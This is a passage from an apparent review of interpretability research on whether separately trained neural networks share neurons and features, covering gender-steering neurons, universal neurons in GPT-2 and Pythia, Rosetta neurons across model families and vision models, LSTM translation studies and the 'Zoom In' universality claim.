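Recent attempts to control gender also use directions or larger groups of neurons. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) reduces gender bias with a steering vector and tests whether the vector also works on tasks such as filling in a missing pronoun or naming a person's occupation given their first name.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for sets of feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It had the models rewrite English sentences in one of the three forms with the neurons for the other two switched off. Most of the neurons it found were in the earliest layers, as in GPT-2.

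The method changed word choice only slightly. When Qwen wrote feminine sentences, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points on the larger of the two datasets, which is roughly one extra feminine word in 30 sentences of about 20 words each. The biggest gain in either model was 0.89 points. For neutral sentences, the method clearly raised the share of neutral words in only one of four tests.

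The prompt already asks for the target gender, which leaves little room for improvement. Two human judges found the right gender in 85% and 87% of the rewritten sentences without the intervention, and in 99% and 94% with it. By the first judge's ratings, the share of sentences that kept their meaning rose from 98% to 100%, but by the second's it fell from 93% to 86%. The neurons seem to help a model follow an instruction to change the gender, which is a weaker result than changing it without one.

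In translation, research has concentrated on diagnosis. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of only one attempt to control gender through a translation model's internals, by Bau and colleagues. They instead measured whether English-to-Italian models use the gender information in a sentence. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", the pronoun shows the housekeeper's gender, which Italian has to mark on the noun. They paired each such sentence with a copy that replaces "she" with "he", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got the gender right in both.

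Three widely used transformer models did this for 6%, 30% and 38% of pairs. Choosing each gender at random would get 25%. The weakest model does worse because it usually gives a profession the same gender whatever the pronoun.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, repeated the test with three related language models of 7 billion parameters. The original model, Llama 2, got 13% of pairs right. Further training on multilingual and translated text barely changed this (12%), but training the model to follow translation instructions raised it to 37%. The instruction-trained model gave the profession the right gender for more women than Llama 2 did (52%, up from 23%), but for fewer men (73%, down from 81%).

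These pairs could be used for the experiment that Bau and colleagues didn't run. We could record each neuron's activation on "housekeeper" in the "he" and "she" versions, as Vig and colleagues did with "nurse" and "man", then change a few neurons from one value to the other and see whether the Italian noun changes. The new values would be values the model really produces, and the test would concern a person's gender. It would work best in a model whose encoder reads the whole sentence before the decoder starts, because the pronoun often comes after the profession.

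## Do transformer language models also share neurons?

Five of the six people who wrote the LSTM papers later applied the same kind of test to pretrained language models. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet with between 3 and 24 layers. They ran the models over the same English text and calculated five measures of how similar any two layers are:

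| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| neuronsim | Neuron with neuron | Each neuron's largest absolute correlation with a neuron in the other layer, averaged over the layer |
| mixedsim | Neuron with layer | How well all the neurons in the other layer predict each neuron, averaged over the layer |
| svsim | Layer with layer | Average SVCCA coefficient |
| pwsim | Layer with layer | The weighted average of Morcos, Raghu and Bengio |
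| ckasim | Layer with layer | CKA |

The first measure is MaxCorr restricted to one layer, and the second is close to LinReg. But mixedsim divides the size of the prediction by the size of the neuron's own activations, so a neuron no longer gets a good score just because it barely varies.

The measures give different results for models with different architectures. Layers of the same model are similar under neuronsim, but layers of different models are not. Different models are fairly similar under ckasim, especially in their lower layers. Similarities between models are highest under mixedsim, so a neuron in one model often has no single counterpart in another, but a weighted sum of the other model's neurons predicts it well. Mixedsim can hardly be lower than neuronsim, though, because its regression can always put all its weight on the best single neuron. Wu and colleagues concluded that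 different architectures have similar representations but different individual neurons.

The models also had different training data, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences. They didn't compare two copies of the same model trained from different starting weights, which would be the easiest case for finding shared neurons.

### Which coordinates count as neurons?

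In this study, as in Durrani and colleagues' work, a neuron is a coordinate of a layer's output. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, coordinate by coordinate, so coordinate 17 in layer 5 keeps much of its value from layer 4. That alone would make neurons in different layers of the same model look similar. There is less reason to expect neurons to match between models, because few constraints prevent a network from using a rotated version of the output vector.

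*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random seeds (the numbers that set a model's random starting weights). For each pair, it found the rotation that best maps one copy's 512-dimensional vectors onto the other's. The distance between this rotation and the identity matrix, which changes nothing, averaged 31.99, almost the same as a random rotation would give (√(2 × 512), or 32.00).

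The match is close, but this distance doesn't distinguish a rotation from a reordering. A random reordering of 512 coordinates leaves about one in place, which gives a distance of √(2 × 511), or 31.97. Two models with identical neurons in a different order would therefore give nearly the same distance.

Most later work uses the units inside the feed-forward layers instead. Such a layer computes:

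```
MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out
```

A neuron is one coordinate of σ(W_in x + b_in), where σ is GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GeLU acts on each coordinate separately, so these coordinates are special in the same way as an LSTM's.

### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared neurons where they were most likely to exist, in models that differ only in their random seeds. They used five copies of GPT-2 medium and five of GPT-2 small. For each size, they chose one copy as the reference and correlated each of its neurons with every neuron in the other four, across all layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 feed-forward neurons, or 98,304 in total, so comparing two copies involves 9.7 billion pairs.

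The correlations cover 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. To avoid storing all the activations, Gurnee and colleagues kept running totals for each neuron and each pair of neurons, and calculated the correlations from those.

The correlations between neurons in the transformer language models are signed. As in the image networks of Li and colleagues, this does little harm, because GeLU turns large negative inputs into almost zero.

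### The rotated baseline

Gurnee and colleagues also calculated a baseline, which the LSTM papers lacked, by mixing up the other model's neurons. They multiplied the activations V of each layer by a matrix R of random numbers, which is roughly a rotation, then looked for the best match among the new coordinates. The mixed layer contains the same information as before, but no longer neuron by neuron. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average difference between the two best matches over the other models m:

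```
excess(i) = average [ max ρ(v_i, v_j)  −  max ρ(v_i, (RV)_j) ]
               m       j                   j
```

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other copies have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and its best matches after mixing have correlations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.25, so the excess is 0.55. A second neuron also averages 0.8 before mixing, but it averages 0.4 after mixing because much of what it responds to also shows up in random mixtures. Its excess is 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, so only the first qualifies. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary.

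The baseline deals with one of the problems in the LSTM studies. If many neurons in a layer drift upwards over a text, most random mixtures will drift too, and the formula subtracts this shared trend. But two neurons that respond to overlapping but different things, such as commas and all punctuation, can still pass the test if random mixtures contain little of either signal.

The baseline can also rule out neurons that two models share exactly. Suppose the other model has a perfect copy of our neuron in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons. If all the neurons have equal variance, the best random mixture correlates with ours at only about 0.06. This rises to about 0.34 if the copy accounts for 1% of the layer's variance, and to about 0.77 if it accounts for 10%, so even a perfect match can then exceed the baseline by at most about 0.23. The test therefore favours neurons that make up a small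 part of their layer's activity.

### How many neurons pass?

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5, or about 1.3%. For a comparison between models, Gurnee and colleagues give slightly different figures:

| Model | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its percentage of universal neurons. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with nearly duplicate weights than the other two models.

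Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the comparison behind MaxCorr and MinCorr, again with signed correlations. For each neuron, they found the best match in each of the four other copies and subtracted the lowest of these correlations from the highest. The average gap was 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The first figure is small partly because most neurons have no good match in any copy, and a neuron whose best correlation is 0.2 can hardly have a large gap. The second figure is more informative. If a neuron has a close match in one copy of GPT-2, it usually has one in all of them, so ranking by the best or the worst match makes little difference. The LSTM tense neuron, by contrast, had a MaxCorr of 0.69 and a MinCorr of 0.03.

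### What the universal neurons respond to

To identify what the neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Most of the tests label each token as having a property or not and calculate how much of a neuron's variance the label explains, as Bau and colleagues did with position and word identity. They describe these families:

| Family | Active on | Where |
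|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | – |
| Previous token | Any token that follows, for example, a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Certain distances from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread over the network |
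| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine, places in Japan or text that isn't in English | – |

Unigram neurons are the most common. They include alphabet neurons, which exist for 18 of the 26 letters. The families overlap a good deal with the top neurons in the LSTM encoders, many of which responded to particular words, punctuation or position.

The position neurons are more surprising in GPT-2 than in an LSTM. A recurrent encoder has to count words to track position, but GPT-2 receives a learned position vector with each token, so its position neurons seem to repeat information it already has. They also track position within a passage of up to 512 tokens, whereas the LSTM neurons track position within a sentence, because Bau and colleagues fed their encoders one sentence at a time.

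Some universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. In the later layers, almost all of them raise or lower the probability of particular groups of tokens. For example, one makes any number from 1700 to 2050 less likely. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower them outnumber them at the very end. A translation encoder has no direct equivalent of these neurons because it doesn't predict the next word.

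Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons have larger weights and are active less often, and their inputs are usually negative but occasionally very high. Gurnee and colleagues expect this pattern from a neuron that responds to one specific thing. They found that universal neurons usually have a clear interpretation, but they didn't inspect the non-universal ones in the same way, so we can't tell from the families how much more interpretable the universal neurons are.

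### Do they appear early, and does the model need them?

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They used versions saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and 5 million tokens from the Pile. These are the percentages of universal neurons at three thresholds:

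| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

A modest change in the threshold doubles or halves the result, so no single percentage means much. Nandan and colleagues' 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the same kind of model, probably in part because Nandan and colleagues used an easier rule, judging each pair of copies separately instead of averaging over four. A neuron with an excess of 0.6 in one copy and 0.3 in the other three counts as universal for the first pair, but its average is only 0.375.

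Nandan and colleagues say that universal neurons emerge early. But their first saved version comes a quarter of the way through training, when the share of universal neurons is already 83% of its later level, so most of the emergence must have happened before their first measurement.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. This is far above chance, since only about one neuron in twenty is universal. It fits the LSTM result that comparing saved versions of one model finds many of the same neurons as comparing separate models. But we'd need to know whether universal neurons change less during training than other neurons, which Nandan and colleagues didn't measure.

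They also set universal neurons to zero, which substantially increased the model's loss and the KL divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities changed. Zeroing those in the first layer did by far the most damage, perhaps because so many neurons there identify the current word.

Zero is a more natural replacement here than in an LSTM, because a universal neuron's output is usually close to zero anyway.

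The comparison with other neurons is harder to accept. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons barely changed the predictions. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small works almost normally with about 94% of its feed-forward neurons switched off, and they don't explain how this is possible. They also call these neurons a control group, so they may have zeroed only a sample. If the sample was as large as the universal group, this test would provide the kind of comparison that the LSTM erasure tests lacked.

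Even then, weight size could explain part of the result. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing one probably changes the rest of the network more than removing a typical neuron does. Comparing them with non-universal neurons that have equally large weights would show whether sharing matters beyond weight size.

### Larger models and different families

Gurnee and Nandan's teams searched for shared neurons only in models with a few hundred million parameters. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched models with up to 30 billion parameters, each with 40,000 to 2 million neurons. They paired models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and compared them on about 10 million tokens.

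They count two neurons as shared if each is the other's best match, however weak the correlation, and call them Rosetta neurons. If similarities were independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a partner by chance. Real similarities aren't independent, and Dravid and colleagues found only a marginal number of pairs in untrained networks, which didn't tend to increase with network size.

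In trained models, the number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls by 60%. The same trend held for neurons with matches in three families. This supports the suggestion that shared neurons become a smaller part of larger models. It doesn't support the idea that their number falls, although the percentages for GPT-2 imply about 1,530 universal neurons in the small model and 1,253 in the medium one.

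Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, with the r-th feature worth r^−β and β above 1. If s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron captures feature r, a network with N neurons chooses the values of s_r as follows:

```
maximise   Σ r^−β log(1 + s_r)     subject to   Σ s_r ≤ κN
           r                                    r

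solution:  s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1  for r < r₀,  otherwise 0
```

The constant κ sets how much clean representation each neuron allows. Because of the logarithm, improving a muddled feature is worth more than improving a clean one. The cut-off r₀ and the number of features clean enough for two models to match both grow in proportion to N^(1/β).

With β = 2, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the cut-off. If the cut-off rises from 200 to 400, the cleanness of feature 100 rises from 3 to 15. Existing shared neurons should therefore become more specific while new ones appear. The model can produce any exponent below 1, depending on β, so the observed range is a weak test of it.

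The prediction about specificity is a better test, and the results supported it. As Pythia models got larger, the output weights of shared neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens, while those of the other neurons didn't. Shared neurons also responded more to code and mathematics.

Dravid and colleagues used one shared neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages. The shared neuron had an F1 of 0.98, while an unshared neuron that also responds to JavaScript had an F1 of 0.09. This compares only one neuron of each kind, so the gap may not be typical.

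Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, tested whether neurons shared between models are also more interpretable. Their sharing score is the same as MaxCorr for a single pair of models, including the absolute value. Among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, neurons with a higher automatic interpretability score tended to have better matches, but the relationship was weaker than in vision models. They tested the language models on 100,000 frequent words, one at a time, so the test could not show what a neuron does if it responds to the previous token or to the topic of a passage.

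### Why the LSTM results aren't comparable

The LSTM studies have no percentage to set beside 1.3% or 4.2%, because they ranked neurons without deciding how many count as shared. The designs also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Unit | What varies between models | Rule for a match | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Output of the top LSTM layer | Training sentences, target language, starting weights | None, only a ranking | None |
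| Gurnee and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Random seed | Average excess above 0.5 | Rotated layer |
| Nandan and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Random seed | Excess above 0.5 in one pair | Rotated layer |
| Dravid and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Model family, including design and data | Mutual best match | Untrained networks |

GPT-2 medium has almost 200 times as many neurons as the LSTM layer, so it can have a separate neuron for a single letter or for years. The tests also used different text. A neuron for Japanese place names can show a strong correlation on 100 million varied tokens, but United Nations documents may rarely activate it.

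The tense neuron illustrates the effect of varying the target language. Its best matches in the 17 other LSTM models have an average absolute correlation of 0.40, so it would miss the 0.5 threshold even if the baseline were zero. In the two other English-to-Arabic models, the average is 0.62, so the neuron would pass with any baseline below about 0.12.

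## How much of the later universality claim did this work anticipate?

The percentages of universal neurons in GPT-2 test one version of a broader claim, that separately trained networks learn the same features and connect them in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues took the claim from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team at OpenAI that had spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, mostly in one image classifier. The essay makes three claims:

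1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, and is often just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

The third claim is universality. Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

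*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It reported a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that appeared in image classifiers with several different designs and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet photographs. It had not yet compared circuits systematically. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah went further, saying that a network is "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

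Whether universality holds affects how researchers spend their time. If it holds in its strongest form, they could catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table, and use it on every new model. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope those stop changing every year.

### Four levels of the claim

Two networks can be alike in some ways and different in others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels, illustrated here with invented examples from translation:

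| Level | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Outputs for the same inputs | Both translate "supported" with a past-tense verb |
| Algorithmic | The steps of the calculation | Both work out the tense from the ending "-ed" |
| Representational | The information in their vectors | A probe can read tense from either encoder |
| Implementation | Individual components | Each encoder has one neuron that tracks tense |

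Two encoders can represent the same feature but compute it differently. For example, both could have a tense neuron, but one could use the verb's ending and the other nearby words such as "yesterday". The two neurons would correlate strongly on most sentences, so MaxCorr would match them.

The universality claim about circuits is mainly about algorithms, because the weights between features determine how the network calculates one feature from another. The claim about features concerns representation, or implementation when a feature is a single neuron.

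Like the part of the universality claim about features, Bau and colleagues' hypothesis covers both representation and implementation. They expected different translation models to learn similar properties (representation) and therefore to develop similar important neurons (implementation), but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

### The two claims side by side

| | Bau and colleagues | Olah and colleagues |
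|---|---|---|
| Shared unit | Neuron, or direction in SVCCA | Direction, often a single neuron |
| Circuits | Not studied | Part of the claim |
| Differences between models | Training sentences, starting weights, target language | Architecture, training images |
| Way of finding matches | Correlation over a test set | Looking for features they already knew |
| Main use of recurrence | Finding important neurons | Deciding whether findings carry over to other models |
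| Chance baseline | None | None |
| Share of neurons that recur | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The translation work was more systematic. Bau and colleagues compared every neuron in one layer of 18 models to find those that recurred across models. Olah and colleagues first identified a feature in one network and then looked for it in others. Gurnee and colleagues later argued that the universality hypothesis suggests looking for universal features as a way to find important ones. Bau and colleagues had already used that strategy on translation models, and had erased the neurons they found to test whether they were important.

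The researchers also varied the task, which is necessary to test a claim of universality "across models and tasks". The GPT-2 studies did not do this. The results were mixed, since the tense neuron recurred across target languages but mostly not in the models that only copied English.

The erasure results support only part of the paper's hypothesis. Erasing the most widely shared neurons hurt translation the most, which shows that more widely shared neurons tend to be more important. It doesn't show that sharing is common, because any ranking has a top 50, even if no neuron has a close match in another model. The tense and parenthesis neurons are better evidence that particular neurons recur across models.

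Olah and colleagues also cautioned that correlated neurons in different networks may detect different things, such as fur in one and a dog's whole body in the other. This objection applies directly to the translation work. They wanted researchers to establish what several features are, then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models.

Bau and colleagues used labels to check that the neurons they had matched by correlation also predict tense, which is partial evidence that these neurons represent the same feature. But a neuron that detects words ending in "s" would also predict the present tense fairly well, and the original tense neuron seems to rely partly on such endings.

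Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors. One is the neuron's response to artificial images that vary a single property, such as the angle of a curve. The equivalent for tense would be pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, including some with irregular verbs, so that the verb's ending doesn't reveal the tense.

### What a comparison of circuits would have required

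Neither group of translation researchers compared weights between models, although this is fairly easy to do with an LSTM. At each word, the recurrent (R) matrices connect every neuron in a layer to every other neuron in the same layer, so the top layer alone contains circuits.

Suppose neurons a and b in one model match neurons a' and b' in another. Let s_a be 1 if a and a' correlate positively and −1 if they correlate negatively, and define s_b in the same way. If the two models share the connection from a to b, its weights should satisfy:

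```
R_g[b,a]  ≈  s_a s_b R'_g[b',a']      candidate
R_i[b,a]  ≈  s_a R'_i[b',a']          input gate (likewise forget and output)
```

The signs differ because reversing neuron b reverses its candidate weights but does not change its gates. For example, if a has a match of opposite sign, b has a match of the same sign, and the candidate weight from a to b is 0.8, we'd expect the corresponding weight in the other model to be about −0.8. Comparing these differences with those for randomly chosen pairs of neurons would show whether the connections recur more than they would by chance. Comparing connections would also help distinguish a tense neuron that relies on word endings from one that relies on context, since the second would need stronger connections from neurons that store information about earlier words.

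### Priority and influence

The idea that separately trained networks learn the same features is older than both the translation work and *Zoom In*. Bau and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Li and colleagues' work on image networks, and claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied such methods to translation or other language tasks before. They added a ranking of neurons by how much they recurred across networks, and tested it by erasing neurons.

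Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that others had suggested universality before. They cite Li and colleagues, the SVCCA paper and the study by Kornblith and colleagues that introduced CKA. They cite some work on language too, including the discovery of a neuron for sentiment, but neither of the two translation papers. (The Bau in their reference list is David Bau, the lead author of a study of image networks. Anthony Bau led the translation study.)

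Bau and colleagues published first, but there is no sign that they influenced *Zoom In*. Olah began trying to understand neurons through their weights in 2018 and presented the essay's ideas in a talk in 2019, the year the translation paper appeared at a conference. The two projects probably developed in parallel, both drawing on the work of Li and colleagues.

Gurnee and colleagues name Bau and colleagues' translation paper as one of three studies that inspired their correlation test, along with one by Li and colleagues and a 2023 study of vision models. They also cite the translation paper for the idea that components common to many models are likely to be more fundamental.

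Nandan and colleagues ran an erasure test on GPT-2 that closely resembles the one run on translation models. They cite Gurnee and colleagues but not the translation papers, so any influence was probably indirect.

### Shared neurons in vision models

In *Rosetta Neurons*, the 2023 study that Gurnee and colleagues cite, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for shared neurons in eight vision models. These models were more varied than the LSTM encoders. Five analyse images and three generate them, and their training data ranged from labelled photographs to unlabelled images.

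An image generator takes random numbers as input, so the researchers couldn't show it the same photographs as a classifier. Instead, they had a generator produce images, recorded its activations, and fed the images to the other models. They correlated neurons across every position in every image, and kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. With 1,600 images, they typically found about 50 shared concepts, including noses, ears, outlines and the colour red.

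To test what a matched neuron does, the researchers lowered its target value and searched for a new input to the generator that would produce that value. This removed the beer from a glass in one image and the food from a plate in another. Unlike the translation experiments, this method never puts an abnormal value into the network. However, the search can change many other neurons, so the result doesn't show that the matched neuron alone controls the beer. They had also tried changing neurons directly, but this created artefacts in large generators.

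They also found a clear case of the problem that Olah and colleagues had described. In a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched neurons in two models responded to the place where the tongue would normally be. Although the neurons match, they may respond to the surroundings of a tongue rather than the tongue itself.

Dravid and colleagues' 2026 follow-up found a power law in vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, similar to the one in language models, in which the proportion of shared neurons shrinks as models grow. The original method had failed on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, but the follow-up succeeded with versions that generate an image in a single step.

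To estimate how many matches arise by chance, Dravid and colleagues also shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other model's, then repeated the matching. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, with no steady increase as models grew. This baseline rules out matches that come only from the range of values each neuron takes. It can't detect the tongue problem, because shuffling also destroys the real correlation between tongues and their surroundings.

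To measure how specific the vision neurons are, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate each neuron and asked whether those images share a single visual feature. As models grew, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose among shared neurons and fell among the others. These results support universality in single neurons, but for a shrinking part of the network. Dravid and colleagues caution that shared neurons don't capture everything that models have in common.

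### Evidence that networks differ

According to Gurnee and colleagues, earlier findings on networks with the same architecture were mixed. They cite a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues in which networks with different starting weights "exhibit very low similarity". They also cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues joined parts of different networks with a linear map. The combined networks lost little performance, which suggests that the original networks represent similar information.

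Part of the disagreement comes from how much a method may transform one network before comparing it with another. One-to-one matching can only reorder the neurons. Joining two networks with a linear map also allows rotations and rescaling, so it can succeed even when no single neuron has a counterpart in the other network. A failure to match neurons is therefore only weak evidence that the networks don't share information.

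Small artificial tasks allow a better test of circuits, because researchers can sometimes work out a network's whole algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues report that in 2023 Chughtai and colleagues found "mixed evidence" for universality in toy models, and that other studies found several algorithms for the same task. These results count against the strongest form of the claim, that training always leads to the same circuits. They are weaker evidence about large models trained on natural text, where some circuits may recur and others may not.

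### Directions as the shared units

Since *Zoom In* defines features as directions, universality doesn't require shared neurons. Two networks could each represent "plural" along a direction, even if the feature is spread over different neurons in each. The finding that few of GPT-2's neurons are universal is therefore evidence against shared neurons, a narrower claim than the one Olah and colleagues made. Gurnee and colleagues take this finding as a sign that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

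Bau and colleagues had allowed for information being spread across several neurons, in one of the two models with LinReg and in both with SVCCA. Removing a few SVCCA directions did heavy damage, which also suggests that this distributed information matters.

More recent work often looks for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. For an activation vector h with D coordinates, the autoencoder learns K features, where K is much larger than D:

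```
z = f(W_e h + b_e)        strength of each feature
ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)        reconstruction of h
```

Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_d gives the direction of one feature.

Requiring most entries to be zero helps a sparse autoencoder identify particular features, which SVCCA can't always do. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "plural noun" as (0.6, 0.8) and "past-tense verb" as (−0.8, 0.6). Describing a plural noun by its neurons takes two nonzero numbers, while describing it by its feature takes only one, so a sparse autoencoder favours the feature directions. If another network contains the same two features in different directions, every direction in the first layer is perfectly correlated with one in the other network. SVCCA then correctly shows that the networks share all their information, but it can't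 single out the direction for plural nouns.

SVCCA also finds at most as many directions as a layer has neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, as *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests, SVCCA can't separate them all.

The freedom to choose directions in both models makes chance agreement a bigger problem too. For two layers with n unrelated neurons each, compared on T independent words, the highest coefficient that SVCCA would find by chance is roughly:

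```
ρ = 2 √( c (1 − c) ),     where c = n / T
```

This assumes that the first step of SVCCA keeps all n directions. With 500 neurons and 10,000 words, c is 0.05 and ρ is about 0.44. A single neuron's best match among 500 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.03. Comparing directions therefore requires either a baseline or a second set of words to check the correlations on. A sparse autoencoder has an advantage here because it finds each network's features separately, before anyone compares them.

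According to Nandan and colleagues, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) found significant alignment between the features of different language models. This supports universality at the level of directions, which the LSTM work had begun to explore using LinReg and SVCCA.

But an autoencoder also starts from random weights, which can affect the features it finds. If two autoencoders trained on the same network shared, say, 40% of their features, and two trained on different networks shared 35%, then 35% would be close to the most we could expect even if the networks were identical. Without the same-network figure, we couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from the networks or from the autoencoders.
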